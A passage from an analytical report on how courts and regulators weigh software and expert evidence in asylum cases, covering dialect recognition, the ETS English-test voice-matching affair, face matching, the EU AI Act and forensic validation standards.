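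Lord Carnwath also objected to giving extra weight to reports that express certainty. He wrote that a report's weight should depend on the strength of the reasoning and expertise behind its conclusion, not on the analyst's confidence. The same objection applies to Farid's 71 percent. A DIAS report would have trouble meeting these conditions, because it contains no sounds or words that a judge could check and doesn't show which recordings the software compared with the speaker's.

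The conditions are strict about reasons but don't include an error rate. The closest thing is a suggestion that analysts might have to disclose each time a court rejected their conclusions. That would help claimants, but a court can reject a correct report, and most reports never reach a court.

Matras reports that tribunals in England have criticised the methods of Verified, Sprakab's successor, since 2017. His team wrote counter-reports for several dozen appeals, all of which succeeded as far as he knows. The true success rate may be slightly lower, because one of the nine appeals whose outcome he knew in his earlier study of Verified's reports failed. In 2020 the borders inspectorate called for a quality threshold for language reports. It wanted the Home Office to consider the report writers' training in the language concerned and whether others can check the comparison recordings.

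Matras, drawing on Patrick, points out that people who write language reports for a government need not qualify as expert witnesses, but a linguist who challenges their reports in court must. A refused applicant therefore has to find and pay someone better qualified than the person whose report led to the refusal.

### The recording and the counter-expert in Dutch and Swiss practice

Dutch courts treat a language report from the immigration service as expert advice to the minister. The minister may rely on it if the authors worked carefully, explained their reasoning and reached a conclusion that follows from it. An applicant who disagrees can get the recording and commission a counter-report from another expert. If the counter-report gives concrete reasons for doubt, the minister has to address them, but a general claim that language analysis can be wrong is not enough.

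This system gives the applicant a real chance to answer, but it leaves the judge to choose between two experts, usually without knowing how often either is right. In five of the eight old cases checked after the Dutch amnesty, the counter-expert had supported a false claim, so a judge can't simply believe whichever expert wrote last.

The Swiss migration authority has its own language unit, LINGUA. Swiss courts give its reports more weight than ordinary written information if the analyst is qualified and neutral and gives convincing reasons, but they don't treat the reports as formal expert opinions. The authority doesn't have to hand over the full report, because applicants could pass on what analysts listen for. But it must tell the applicant the essential content and the analyst's background, and let them respond.

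The Swiss concern is reasonable, because a list of tell-tale words would soon circulate. But an applicant who knows only the main findings can't easily tell whether the analyst misheard a word. Giving the full report to an independent linguist who promises not to share it would meet both concerns. The same arrangement could work for the internal details of DIAS.

### How ETS searched for repeated voices

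In 2014 the Home Office turned from identifying where speakers came from to identifying the speakers themselves. Many migrants who wanted to stay in Britain had to pass an English test, such as the TOEIC, run by the American organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS). On 10 February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast secret film of two test centres where better English speakers took the test for candidates. Clients paid £500 for a guaranteed pass, and the stand-ins earned £50 per exam.

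The Home Office made ETS check its British results. The Upper Tribunal's *DK and RK* (2022) describes the process, and other sources add a few details:

1. ETS converted its recordings of the speaking tests into a format that its matching software could read.
2. The software compared the voices and flagged any that seemed to appear under more than one candidate's name. ETS bought the technology from a vendor that it did not name to British officials, according to a recent Upper Tribunal decision.
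3. People listened to the flagged recordings. A test became "invalid" only if two members of staff agreed with the software, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.
4. ETS also cancelled results as "questionable" if there were other irregularities, for instance if many tests at the same centre were invalid.

Listeners were essential because the software searched for matches across many recordings, as face software searches a database. One of the centres, Universal Training Centre in Watford, ran 795 tests in the period covered by a later criminal trial. Comparing every recording with every other would involve about 316,000 pairs. If the software wrongly matched only one pair in 10,000, it would have produced about 32 false matches at that centre alone.

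At one stage the software had flagged 33,000 results. Listeners confirmed more than 80 percent of them and rejected thousands. Some of the rejected matches may have been correct, since an expert later told the judges that he expected far more missed cheats than false accusations.

A Home Office analyst told the tribunal that ETS had cancelled 64 percent of results overall and every result at one London centre, New London College. A 2019 investigation by the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found that ETS had classed 58 percent of about 58,000 British tests as invalid and 39 percent as questionable. The figures probably differ because they cover different sets of tests.

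The Home Office alleged fraud only where a result was invalid. In 2014 and 2015 it made more than 40,000 decisions to cancel or refuse permission to stay, according to Lewis's *Preparing and Presenting ETS Applications*. It acted before it understood the method well. Officials heard how the matching worked when they visited ETS's headquarters in New Jersey in June 2014. By then the Home Office had already cut short an Indian student's permission to stay, ending it on 12 May. The student is known as DK. The National Audit Office also found that the Home Office started cancelling visas without an expert opinion on the voice evidence.

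### The Home Office loses in 2016

The tribunal heard live witnesses on the evidence in *SM and Qadir* (2016), where the Home Office had to prove dishonesty and failed. The president of the tribunal, Mr Justice McCloskey, found that the Home Office's general evidence was enough to require an answer from the two appellants. But that evidence had "multiple frailties", and after the appellants gave their own, he was not satisfied that they had cheated. Free Movement's *Tribunal rejects Home Office fraud allegation in ETS case* (2016) reports that the two Home Office witnesses did not impress him. ETS had also refused to provide the voice recordings, so neither the appellants nor the judges could listen to them.

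In its ruling, the tribunal stressed that each case depends on its own facts, and other appellants continued to lose. By 2019, according to the National Audit Office, immigration courts had heard about 12,500 appeals from people affected by the affair, and about 3,600 had succeeded. The number of successful appeals doesn't show how many people were falsely accused, because an appeal can succeed on other grounds, such as family life.

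The 2016 judges also described how the duty to bring evidence passes between the two sides, which Biggs discusses in *TOEIC 4 Year's On* as the "evidential pendulum". Under this approach, the Home Office must first raise the issue, the appellant must then give a plausible innocent explanation, and the Home Office must disprove it. The tribunal rejected this approach in 2022. The Home Office has to prove dishonesty on the balance of probabilities throughout, and judges weigh all the evidence together.

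### Why the tribunal accepted the evidence in 2022

DK and an Indian woman known as RK both lost in 2022. By then the Home Office's evidence had improved in three ways.

Criminal courts convicted people who ran the fraud and sentenced them in May and September 2016, after the ruling in *SM and Qadir*. At the Watford centre, police found a spreadsheet in which 145 of the 795 tests had a second name in brackets, probably the stand-in's. A manager of New London College kept a similar list of stand-ins.

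Experts had also estimated how often ETS's process led to a false accusation. Dr Harrison, a specialist in audio and speech analysis, suggested about 1 percent, based on a pilot exercise that ETS had run while training its staff. The phonetician Peter French thought the rate might be 3 percent, but the judges understood his figure to reflect a lack of information more than any finding. Neither estimate seems to come from a test on recordings whose speakers had been confirmed.

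Finally, people could now get their recordings. DK and RK had both obtained theirs, and neither claimed that the voice was their own.

The judges combined these points sensibly. They reasoned that an accusation of organised cheating would normally sound unlikely, but that proven fraud at a centre makes each accusation there more plausible. This is the rule for prior and posterior odds in words. The table applies the rule, assuming that ETS's process caught 70 percent of tests taken by stand-ins and wrongly accused either 1 or 3 percent of honest candidates:

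| Tests taken by stand-ins at the centre | Probability of a stand-in after an "invalid" result, with 1% false alarms | The same, with 3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | 19% |
| 18% (145 of 795, as in the Watford spreadsheet) | 94% | 84% |
| 50% | 99% | 96% |

An invalid result was strong evidence of fraud at a centre like the one in Watford, even with the higher false alarm rate, but at an honest centre it would have been too weak to prove fraud on the balance of probabilities. The judges wrote about the fraud in general terms, but the calculation shows that a fair decision requires looking at what happened at the particular centre and, ideally, in the particular session.

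The experts' percentages can also mean the share of all invalid results that were wrong. The National Audit Office's figures imply roughly 34,000 invalid results, so about 340 would be wrong at 1 percent and about 1,000 at 3 percent. The Upper Tribunal, which was deciding two appeals, did not calculate this number, but a minister who cancels permission to stay for tens of thousands of people should want to know it.

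The appellants' accounts did not help them. DK said he had taken his test near his home in Abbey Wood, in south-east London, but the centre was in Watford, on the other side of the city. He remembered ten to twelve people in the room, but the records showed 27. RK insisted that she had taken only one test and had not scored high enough. She could not explain how the Home Office had received a better result from a later test.

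### From a matched voice to a dishonest person

ETS's software and listeners could show that one voice appeared in several tests. To establish that a candidate was dishonest, the Home Office also had to show that ETS had linked the right recording to the right name and that the candidate had agreed to the fraud. The experts' figures of 1 and 3 percent covered neither step.

Disclosing the recording helps an honest candidate if the software and listeners wrongly matched a genuine recording, because the candidate will hear their own voice on it and a phonetician can compare it with a new sample. If another voice is on the recording, the match may be right, but the candidate may still be innocent.

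Professor Sommer, an expert witness for DK, examined how a recording might have ended up under the wrong name. ETS had converted the files several times, and the versions it analysed no longer carried the data that tied them to the originals. He had not found a mix-up and thought an accidental one very unlikely. He said any errors were probably deliberate, for example if a centre had replaced an honest candidate's answers to improve its results.

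The judges replied that corrupt centres would take care to credit each fraudulent test to the customer who had paid for it, and that ETS runs 50 million tests a year and could not survive if it mixed up candidates. These are good arguments against general mix-ups, but weaker against Sommer's example of a centre deliberately crediting a stand-in's answers to an honest candidate.

Evidence from the criminal trial over New London College shows that a candidate might not have agreed to let someone else take her test. Bernita Basnet, a Nepalese woman who spoke good English, came to take her test in May 2013, but a woman sat down next to her and did it for her despite her protests. If ETS had flagged that recording, the match would have been correct, even though Basnet did not want to cheat. She knew what had happened, as Sommer said any candidate would, so a person in her position could at least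 describe it. A candidate who denies noticing anything has a harder case.

Good English does not prove innocence either because, as the tribunal pointed out in 2016, someone who could pass might have other reasons to cheat. DK tested at a lower level in 2017 than he had needed in 2013, which counted against him, but a good score years later would not have cleared him.

Most of the appellants' arguments in 2022 were about possible errors. The judges held that this was not enough, since nearly all evidence could be wrong, and that a person facing generally reliable scientific evidence must give a good reason to distrust it in their own case. This rule is fair for evidence as strong as the ETS results at a proven fraud centre, but it would be unfair if officials applied it to any tool that reports a percentage. ETS had two listeners check each match, outside experts had estimated the false alarm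 rate, and the candidate could listen to the recording and say whether the voice was their own. DIAS has no human check on its results, and the German government denies that the software has an error rate. An applicant can't tell by listening to a recording whether the software chose the wrong dialect.

### What has happened since

The Home Office told Parliament that it saw no need for any major change of approach after the 2022 decision, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that collects parliamentary records. It rewrote its staff instructions, *Educational Testing Service ETS casework instructions*, to include the judges' conclusions. That year the Court of Appeal also allowed a Home Office appeal in *Akter* (New Law Journal, 2022), against a tribunal that had ruled for a Bangladeshi woman because an earlier judge had not dealt with a critical report by a group of MPs.

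In 2024 the Upper Tribunal again called the ETS results strong evidence that requires a credible explanation from the accused. It also held that flaws in how ETS handled fraud concerns internally did not undermine the later check of recordings.

Some claimants still win. In November 2024 a judge allowed an appeal on human rights grounds in a case involving an accusation of test fraud, and the Home Office appealed to the Upper Tribunal. In another appeal there, the Home Office's representative accepted that its written argument had mischaracterised the 2022 decision. The argument concerned what follows when the voice on a disclosed recording is not the appellant's. A ruling about the combined weight of evidence is easily reduced to a rule that one result settles the matter, as happened with the guidance in *RB*.

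### A face match whose method stayed secret

In *Barre v Canada* (2022), the government asked the refugee board to revoke the status of two women whom Canada had recognised as refugees from Somalia. The government believed that their photographs matched those of two Kenyan students who had entered Canada under other names. The women suspected that officials had used Clearview AI, a company whose software searches faces collected from the internet. The government refused to explain how it had found the photographs, and the board accepted the refusal.

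Justice Avvy Go of the Federal Court set the board's decision aside, holding that the board should not have accepted the government's secrecy so readily. The board had also dismissed the women's suspicion because Clearview stopped offering its service in Canada in 2020, although officials could have run the search before then. The court sent the case back for a new hearing without deciding whether the women were the students in the photographs.

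The board could not judge the strength of the match from the two photographs alone, because a search through millions of faces can easily turn up a stranger who looks similar. It therefore needed to know whether there had been a search, how large the database was and how many other candidates the program had returned. Comparing the two pictures by eye can't replace this information, since the software chooses pictures that look alike.

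### A letter that ChatGPT translated

Applicants use software too. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes an appeal that the First-tier Tribunal decided on 5 October 2026. A witness, YR, had written a letter certifying that the appellant was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood, the Egyptian political movement. YR first told the judge that someone had helped him write the letter and that his daughter had translated it. The judge then noticed that the letter ended with a stray sentence offering to adapt the text into a formal affidavit or use more neutral wording.

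Asked about this, YR said he had written the letter in Arabic, had ChatGPT translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The judge regretted that the appellant's solicitors had not spotted the sentence before they filed the letter. The representative opposing the appellant argued that YR had gone further than the appellant in describing the appellant's political role, but he did not claim that the translation made the letter less reliable.

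The tribunal handled the translation reasonably. YR was in the room to answer questions, and his daughter, who knew both languages, had checked the text, though she was not independent. But the judge learned of the machine translation only because YR had carelessly left in a sentence he could have deleted. Without it, nobody would have known to ask. If the program had turned "a member" into "a distinguished member", the exaggeration would have looked like the witness's own, and the judge might have believed the appellant less. The original Arabic letter would settle such a doubt, so a tribunal should have the original whenever it receives a machine translation.

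### Why judges seldom hear an error rate

The judges in all these cases asked similar questions about the expert's qualifications and reasons, and about whether the other side had received the material and could answer it. Experts estimated a false alarm rate only in the ETS cases, and only after the Home Office had begun cancelling visas. In Germany, the court decided the 2023 phone case on the order in which BAMF had taken its steps, so that judgment did not depend on accuracy either.

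One reason is that judges decide individual appeals on the evidence the two sides bring. An applicant cannot measure a method's error rate, and the authority, which could, has little reason to produce a figure that might help the applicant. Lord Carnwath's rule that the Home Office must show the worth of its own expert evidence could change this, if judges took "worth" to include how often the method is right. The EU Court of Justice came close to this in *F*, its 2018 judgment on psychological tests, when it asked whether an expert's methods were reliable enough by scientific standards.

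Another reason is that explanations are easier to judge than statistics. A judge can follow an argument about whether Syrians say *mu* or *miš*, and can tell when an analyst has strayed into advocacy. But a judge who considers only the reasons given might accept a poor analyst's clearly argued but wrong report, and reject well-tested software that is very often right but gives no reasons.

### No court case on DIAS

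According to Verfassungsblog, no court case on DIAS was pending on 22 June 2026. This presumably refers to cases challenging the software itself, since German courts hear many appeals from people tested with it. No later report of such a case has emerged.

Applicants lack the information they would need to sue. BAMF tells them little about the procedure, and it could not explain precisely how officials weigh the result in their decisions. The part of DIAS that compares a recording with the dialect models is software licensed from Nuance, a private company, so a court might have to ask Nuance how it works.

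The way BAMF uses the result also keeps it out of court. If Farid's refusal letter cites only his poor answers about Afghanistan, his lawyer would have to find the speech report in the file, notice that it came before the questions and persuade the judge that his childhood in Mashhad explains both the speech result and the poor answers. The judge could follow that argument without an error rate, but would need one to decide how suspicious the result should have made the official.

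## What do European and national rules require of such evidence?

EU law has a reliability test for expert evidence in asylum cases, which comes from a case about a psychologist's assessment rather than machine evidence. In April 2015 a Nigerian man, known as F, applied for asylum in Hungary and said he feared persecution because he was gay. Officials found no contradictions in his account but refused him because a psychologist who had given him personality tests did not confirm his sexual orientation. Some of the tests were projective, meaning that the psychologist drew conclusions from F's responses to things such as inkblots.

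In January 2018 the EU Court of Justice ruled against such tests in *F* (C-473/16). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *An asylum seeker may not be subjected to a psychological test* (2018), a press release on the judgment, gives its main points:

- Officials may commission an expert report if the way the expert produces it respects fundamental rights.
- They can't refuse someone solely because of the report, and neither they nor the courts are bound by it.
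- The report is acceptable only if the expert's methods are reliable enough.
- An applicant's consent is not necessarily free, because a refusal to take the test may count against them.
- These tests intruded too far into private life, and officials did not need them, since trained staff can judge whether an account is consistent and plausible.

The judges measured reliability by the standards of the international scientific community, but they set no minimum accuracy and left national courts to decide whether a method meets those standards. They remarked that these tests had limited reliability at best. According to *CJEU*, a case summary from the European Database of Asylum Law, a Hungarian forensic institute had approved the psychologist's methods, and the Hungarian court had thought itself bound by the report. An authority that defends its software with another public body's approval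 is in a similar position unless that body has measured how often the software is wrong.

### Does the judgment apply to software?

The ruling covers only reports on sexual orientation. The judges stressed that the tests explored the most intimate parts of a person's life, which describing a picture for two minutes does not do. A court weighing intrusion against usefulness could therefore accept a speech test that is less reliable than a psychological test would have to be.

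But the reason for requiring reliability applies to other methods too. A state may interfere with a Charter right only if the interference serves its purpose, and an unreliable method does little to establish facts. Recording a voice or copying a phone's data also interferes with the rights to privacy and data protection. Applicants are under the same pressure to agree, and section 16 of the German Asylum Act, which Manzotti discusses, requires only that officials inform them before using their speech to determine their origin.

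BAMF's best reply is that a DIAS result is only an indication, not an expert report. That would help it against the rule on sole reliance, but it is a weaker answer on reliability. The ruling, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-473/16 / Judgment* (2018), forbids both "the preparation and use" of the psychologist's report, so an office can't avoid a limit on carrying out a test by promising to give the result little weight.

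The judges also doubted that the report was useful when F's statements contained no contradictions. BAMF runs DIAS on people without a passport before their interview, so in many cases nobody yet knows whether their account is consistent. A British language test is easier to defend on this point because an officer may order one only for a specific reason. *F* therefore gives applicants a good argument that an authority must show its software is reliable before using it, but no court has yet applied the judgment to DIAS.

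### Which tools does the AI Act cover?

The AI Act, an EU regulation from 2024, has more detailed rules for software. It attaches duties to uses that it classes as high-risk. Four of these uses concern migration, asylum and border control:

- lie detectors and similar tools;
- systems that assess the risk a person poses, such as a security risk;
- systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including by assessing how reliable the evidence is;
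- systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except when they verify travel documents.

Authorities may use all of these systems if they fulfil the AI Act's duties. A contributor to Verfassungsblog objects that the Act classifies them as high-risk and prohibits none of them. However, the Act applies in addition to asylum law, so a voice-stress lie detector could meet every duty in the Act and still fail the test in *F*.

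The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how to apply the list. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the guidelines will not be binding, but that national supervisors are expected to follow them. Under the draft, only a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls within a listed use, whether or not a human makes the final decision.

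A provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed, can still claim an exemption for a narrow procedural task, a preparatory task, the improvement of finished human work or the detection of patterns in past decisions. A system that profiles people can never be exempt. The table applies the draft to the tools in asylum files:

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect recognition | Yes | It indicates origin for use in examining the claim |
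| Document check in an asylum claim | Yes | It assesses the reliability of evidence |
| Document check at the border only | No | The exception for travel documents applies |
| Search for a face in asylum files or online | Yes | It identifies a person |
| Phone report that picks out signs of origin | Yes | It supports or challenges the applicant's account |
| Phone report that lists all location data neutrally | Probably not | It may count as preparation |
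| Name software | Probably, if it is AI | It suggests an origin, but a simple frequency table may not be AI |
| Search of interviews for security matters | Yes | It flags a particular person |
| Transcription, translation and neutral summaries | No | They count as preparation |

The draft makes it difficult for BAMF to argue that DIAS is exempt because it only prepares interview questions. The draft's example of speech software covers results that help an official decide what to investigate further, which is how BAMF says it uses DIAS.

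Under the Act, the same document-checking program is high-risk when an asylum official uses it to examine a claim, but not when a border guard uses it to verify a passport. If the guard's result later goes into the asylum file, the applicant may face evidence from software that the Act did not require anyone to test. However, the European Commission treats several linked programs as one system if their joint results influence a decision, so an applicant could argue that the exception for passport checks no longer applies.

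The exemption for summaries is the most doubtful. A program loses it if it adds things the applicant did not mention, judges credibility or links the statements to the law. Omitting something important is not on this list, although the British checks suggest that faulty summaries are common. The draft is stricter about filing software, which may not omit any item. Elsewhere it describes harmless summaries as "non-prioritised", but a program can hardly condense 50 pages without selecting the most important points. The final guidelines should exempt only summaries that the provider has tested for omissions.

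### What would the duties mean for DIAS?

BAMF trains its own dialect models and uses the software itself, so it would probably have the duties of both a provider and a user. The main ones are in Articles 9 to 15, 26 and 27 of the Act:

- **Testing:** The provider must test the system before use, against measures and probability thresholds that it has set in advance.
- **Data:** Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must suit the people and places for which the provider intends the system.
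- **Accuracy:** The system must reach an "appropriate" level, and the provider must state that level and how it measured it in the instructions for use.
- **Logging:** The system must record events automatically, and the authority must keep the logs for at least six months.
- **Human oversight:** The people in charge must understand the system's limits, know that people tend to trust such results too much, and be able to disregard them.
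- **Information:** A public authority must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, and must tell people that it is using the system to help decide their case.

These duties would improve on what BAMF does now. If BAMF had to declare how accurate DIAS is, the German government could hardly go on answering that the software has no error rate. Test data would have to include people like Farid, who learned to speak abroad, because BAMF uses the software on such people. According to Verfassungsblog, BAMF does not specifically train its staff to recognise overreliance on software, or teach them how DIAS works and where it fails, which would fall short of the duty on oversight.

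An amendment in July 2026 also made it clearer when developers may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias. A provider may use such data if other data are inadequate and it protects the sensitive data and deletes them afterwards. BAMF could therefore check whether DIAS contradicts truthful Kurds more often than truthful Arabs from the same country.

The Act sets no numerical accuracy threshold. The provider chooses the thresholds in its own tests, and one office could take "appropriate" to mean 75 percent while another takes it to mean 99 percent. The duty to state accuracy doesn't clearly require a false alarm rate either, so BAMF might try to satisfy it by stating the overall recognition rate it already publishes. For most migration tools, the provider also checks for itself whether it has met the requirements.

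An outside body would normally assess a tool only if it also fell into one of the Act's biometric categories. One of these covers systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics inferred from biometric data. If dialect recognition counted as inferring ethnic origin from a voice, DIAS might need an outside assessment. BAMF would reply that a dialect shows where someone learned to speak, not their ethnicity. The draft lists speech software only among the tools for examining applications.

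Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision with legal effects for them, but only if the authority based the decision on the system's output. If Farid's refusal letter mentions only his interview answers, BAMF could argue that it did not base the decision on the software's output. The log would help him show the order of events, but BAMF would have to keep it for only six months, and an appeal can easily last longer. Germany could require BAMF to keep logs until the case is over.

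### Where migration authorities get lighter treatment

Providers and public authorities must register high-risk systems in an EU database. Most of the database is public, but *Article 49* of the AI Act, published by the European Commission, requires migration authorities and their suppliers to register in a secure, non-public section. Recital 131, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, limits access to that section to the Commission and the national supervisors.

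The entries are also shorter. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, marks in its *Annex II* the details that migration authorities and their suppliers may leave out, including the description of the system's data and logic and the summary of its effects on fundamental rights. Some secrecy makes sense, since a list of security searches could help people evade them. But the same rule covers dialect software that BAMF has publicised since 2017, and a short public entry for it would do no harm.

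Article 77, as amended in July 2026, provides one indirect route to documentation. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through the national supervisor if they need it for their work. An equality body could therefore ask for the DIAS test results. Farid's lawyer could not, but could complain to the equality body.

The other concession concerns remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance without their active involvement. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 14 lets EU or national law drop this rule for migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The Act never required a second person for speech and document tools. The English-test company ETS had two listeners check its voice matches, which is more than the Act would require for a dialect tool today.

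### When do the duties start?

The duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

For systems already in use, the duties apply from December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Otherwise, providers and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The deadline is 31 December 2030 for AI components of the EU's large migration databases if those components were in use before 2 August 2027, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. One such database is Eurodac, which holds applicants' fingerprints and facial images.

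DIAS could therefore run without these duties until August 2030, thirteen years after BAMF introduced it. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether retraining the models on new recordings is a significant change. Replacing i-vectors with a modern neural network would probably count as one. An office that leaves its old software alone gets more time than one that improves it. An authority that introduces a new tool in November 2027 would have almost three years to comply, while one that waits until January 2028 must comply from the first day. The shared tool that the EU's asylum agency plans will probably come too late to get this extra time.

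### Establishing nationality under the EU Pact

The EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum has applied since 12 June 2026. Under its Screening Regulation, officials should establish identity and nationality using documents, biometric data, and data or information that the person has provided or the authorities have obtained from them. Manzotti thinks the last category is broad enough to include a speech recording.

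Officials must record on the screening form whether the person declared their nationality or the authorities confirmed it. This distinction could protect applicants if officials take it seriously. A dialect score can't confirm nationality, so officials with no other evidence should mark the nationality as declared, whether or not the score matches it.

An applicant's objection to the entry goes on the form but need not lead to any inquiry during screening. Manzotti adds that changing a recorded nationality later can be extremely complex.

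The Pact uses a nationality's protection rate, with a threshold of 20 percent, to decide who enters the accelerated procedure, but no rule limits how often the tool that suggests the nationality may be wrong. Suppose a program assigns 5 percent of truthful applicants from a country above the threshold to one below it, and officials follow the program whenever there is no passport. Of 1,000 such applicants without passports, 50 would wrongly enter the accelerated procedure, even if the EU had calculated every protection rate correctly.

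The Pact does not seem to have changed DIAS itself. The Bundestag's *IT-Umstellung in Verbindung mit der Umsetzung der GEAS-Reform* (2026), a government answer from April, lists 14 BAMF systems that the office was adapting to the new rules, and DIAS is not among them.

### The recording, the file and the appeal

Article 14 of the Procedure Regulation adds a new safeguard against errors in translation and summaries by requiring an audio recording of every personal interview. BAMF has had to buy equipment for this. If a program reverses the meaning of an answer, the applicant's lawyer can find someone who knows the language to listen to the original. Applicants can also comment on mistakes in the written record before the official decides. They can't correct a summary they never see, but the recording would at least show what it left out.

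The regulation also gives an applicant's lawyer access to the information in the file on which the decision is or will be based. A dialect score is part of that basis if it shaped the questions put to the applicant and the refusal cites the answers. An office might still claim that the score was only an indication and withhold the report, but that reading would let it hide evidence by relabelling it.

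Article 47 of the EU Charter guarantees an effective remedy before a court. In asylum appeals, the court must examine both the facts and the law in full. A Verfassungsblog article argues that DIAS makes this right harder to exercise, because applicants may object to the result at the interview but know too little about it to challenge it properly. The article also warns of a risk of discrimination against people with mixed or minority dialects.

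*F* strengthens the argument about appeals. If national judges have to decide whether a method is reliable enough, they need its test results, and an authority that withholds them prevents the judges from deciding. A lawyer could ask the judge either to order disclosure or to disregard the speech result and everything that followed from it. If the results are disclosed, neither the Charter nor the Pact's rules set an accuracy threshold for the judge to apply to them.

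### Canada publishes its assessments

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board introduced in 2019, covers systems that replace an official's judgment and those that only assist it. Departments must fill in a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The assessment places a system on one of four levels, depending largely on how seriously the system could affect people.

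Before launch, a department must test for unintended bias and check that the data are relevant, accurate and up to date. It must then monitor results, tell people about the system, explain decisions and offer a way to challenge them. Outside experts must review systems at the second level and above. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision.

The directive's main advantage over the AI Act is that its assessments are published, so a refugee lawyer can read them, while the AI Act's register for migration systems is hidden from the public. But like the AI Act, the directive sets no accuracy threshold, and the scores in its questionnaire measure potential impact, not how often the system is right. It also exempts national security systems.

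The directive may not cover all evidence in refugee hearings, because it governs how departments make their own decisions, while an independent board decides refugee claims. If border officials find a face match and submit it to the board as evidence, as the two Somali women in *Barre* suspected, they could claim that the software did not assist any of their own decisions. The board is not bound by technical rules of evidence and can rely on whatever it finds credible or trustworthy, so it has to raise the question of reliability itself.

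### Britain leaves reliability to the tribunals

The EU's AI Act does not apply to the Home Office, and Britain has no equivalent. British data protection law has special safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The Home Office leaves every refusal to a caseworker, so these safeguards offer little protection against a bad summary.

The immigration tribunals may admit evidence that a civil court would exclude, so reliability affects how much weight the judge gives a report. The conditions the Supreme Court set for language reports are the nearest thing to a general standard. Criminal cases in England and Wales have stricter rules. The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code requires laboratories to validate their methods before using them. A phonetician who compares voices for the police works in a system that expects such validation, but the supplier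 of a speech report on an asylum seeker does not. None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for asylum evidence.

### American immigration courts need not ask for an error rate

US immigration courts belong to the Department of Justice, and the Federal Rules of Evidence do not bind them. An immigration judge may admit evidence if it is probative (it helps to establish a fact) and using it is fundamentally fair. A person facing deportation can object that an untested program's result fails both conditions, but the judge may consider the result even if the government has not produced a validation study.

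Ordinary US federal courts are more demanding than immigration courts. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges have had to check whether an expert's method is reliable, and one factor is its known or potential error rate. In August 2025 a federal rules committee published a draft Rule 707, which would apply similar standards to machine output that a party presents without an expert. Even if the rule became law, it would not bind immigration judges.

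The gap matters more because American law allows judges to disbelieve an asylum seeker over any inaccuracy, even one unrelated to the heart of the claim. If a translation program turned Farid's winter of 1400 into the wrong year, an American judge could count the mismatch against him without learning how often the program gets dates wrong. In a federal court, his lawyer could at least cite *Daubert* and ask for the error rate. But *Daubert* doesn't set a maximum either, so the judge would still have to decide what rate is acceptable.

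## What tests should a tool pass before its result can count?

The rules on asylum evidence require reliable methods but don't specify how to show that a method is reliable. Forensic scientists have developed standards for this in criminal trials, where a wrong match can put an innocent person in prison. Those standards don't bind asylum offices, but most of their requirements also make sense for dialect scores and face matches.

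### What forensic science already requires

In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what else would strengthen forensic evidence. DNA analysis had exposed the weakness of older methods. When the FBI used it to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched under a microscope, it found that 11 percent of the matches were between hairs from different people.

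PCAST's 2016 report distinguishes the validity of a method from the validity of its use in a case. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at levels that suit its purpose. A result has validity as applied if the examiner used the method properly and the test samples were relevant to the case. A dialect program might have foundational validity after good tests on Arabic speakers from five regions, but its result for one applicant would lack validity as applied if the recording were mostly noise.

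PCAST does not accept experience, certificates or professional codes as substitutes for measured error rates. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the bureau had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. He was assuming that the bureau had found every mistake. Sprakab's manager made a similar assumption about the labels in her company's library. In an addendum responding to comments, PCAST (2017) still held that the acceptable error rate depends on the context.

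The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice version 2*, which has applied to criminal work in England and Wales since 2 October 2025, requires a laboratory to set its acceptance criteria before it starts testing. A method that misses any of them fails, and the laboratory must either abandon it or change it and reconsider the tests. The Regulator also tells laboratories to consider whether reusing the same test data would merely tune the method to those data.

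Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021) give the most specific guidance for software that compares voices, in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*. They tell practitioners to stop work on a case if they can't find or produce test data that resemble it closely enough. ETS compared voices to look for people who had taken English tests in someone else's place.

In the United States, draft Rule 707 on machine output has stalled. The text in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* exempts basic scientific instruments. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the responsible committee sent the draft back for revision in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts any version more than three years away.

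Adapted to asylum, these standards lead to eight requirements.

### 1. The result answers the disputed question

Under the British code, a laboratory first writes down what its users need as testable statements, such as "The program distinguishes people who learned Persian in Afghanistan from people who learned it in Iran." "The program verifies the country of origin" is also testable, but no dialect program could pass a fair test of it, because the test would have to include people like Farid.

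Morrison and colleagues want the practitioner to name the two explanations being compared and the population they concern. In Farid's case, the explanations are that he is an Afghan who grew up in Mashhad or that he is an Iranian from Mashhad. If the two groups speak alike, his speech should not count as evidence on this question, however accurate the software is.

### 2. People without a stake test the tool and publish the results

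PCAST wants people with no interest in the outcome to run or oversee the tests, other scientists to have access to the data, and separate groups to reach similar results. The British code is more lenient, since it allows a laboratory's own staff to evaluate the results if they took no part in developing the method or running the tests. PCAST's rule suits asylum decisions better, because the office that buys the tool also defends refusals in court.

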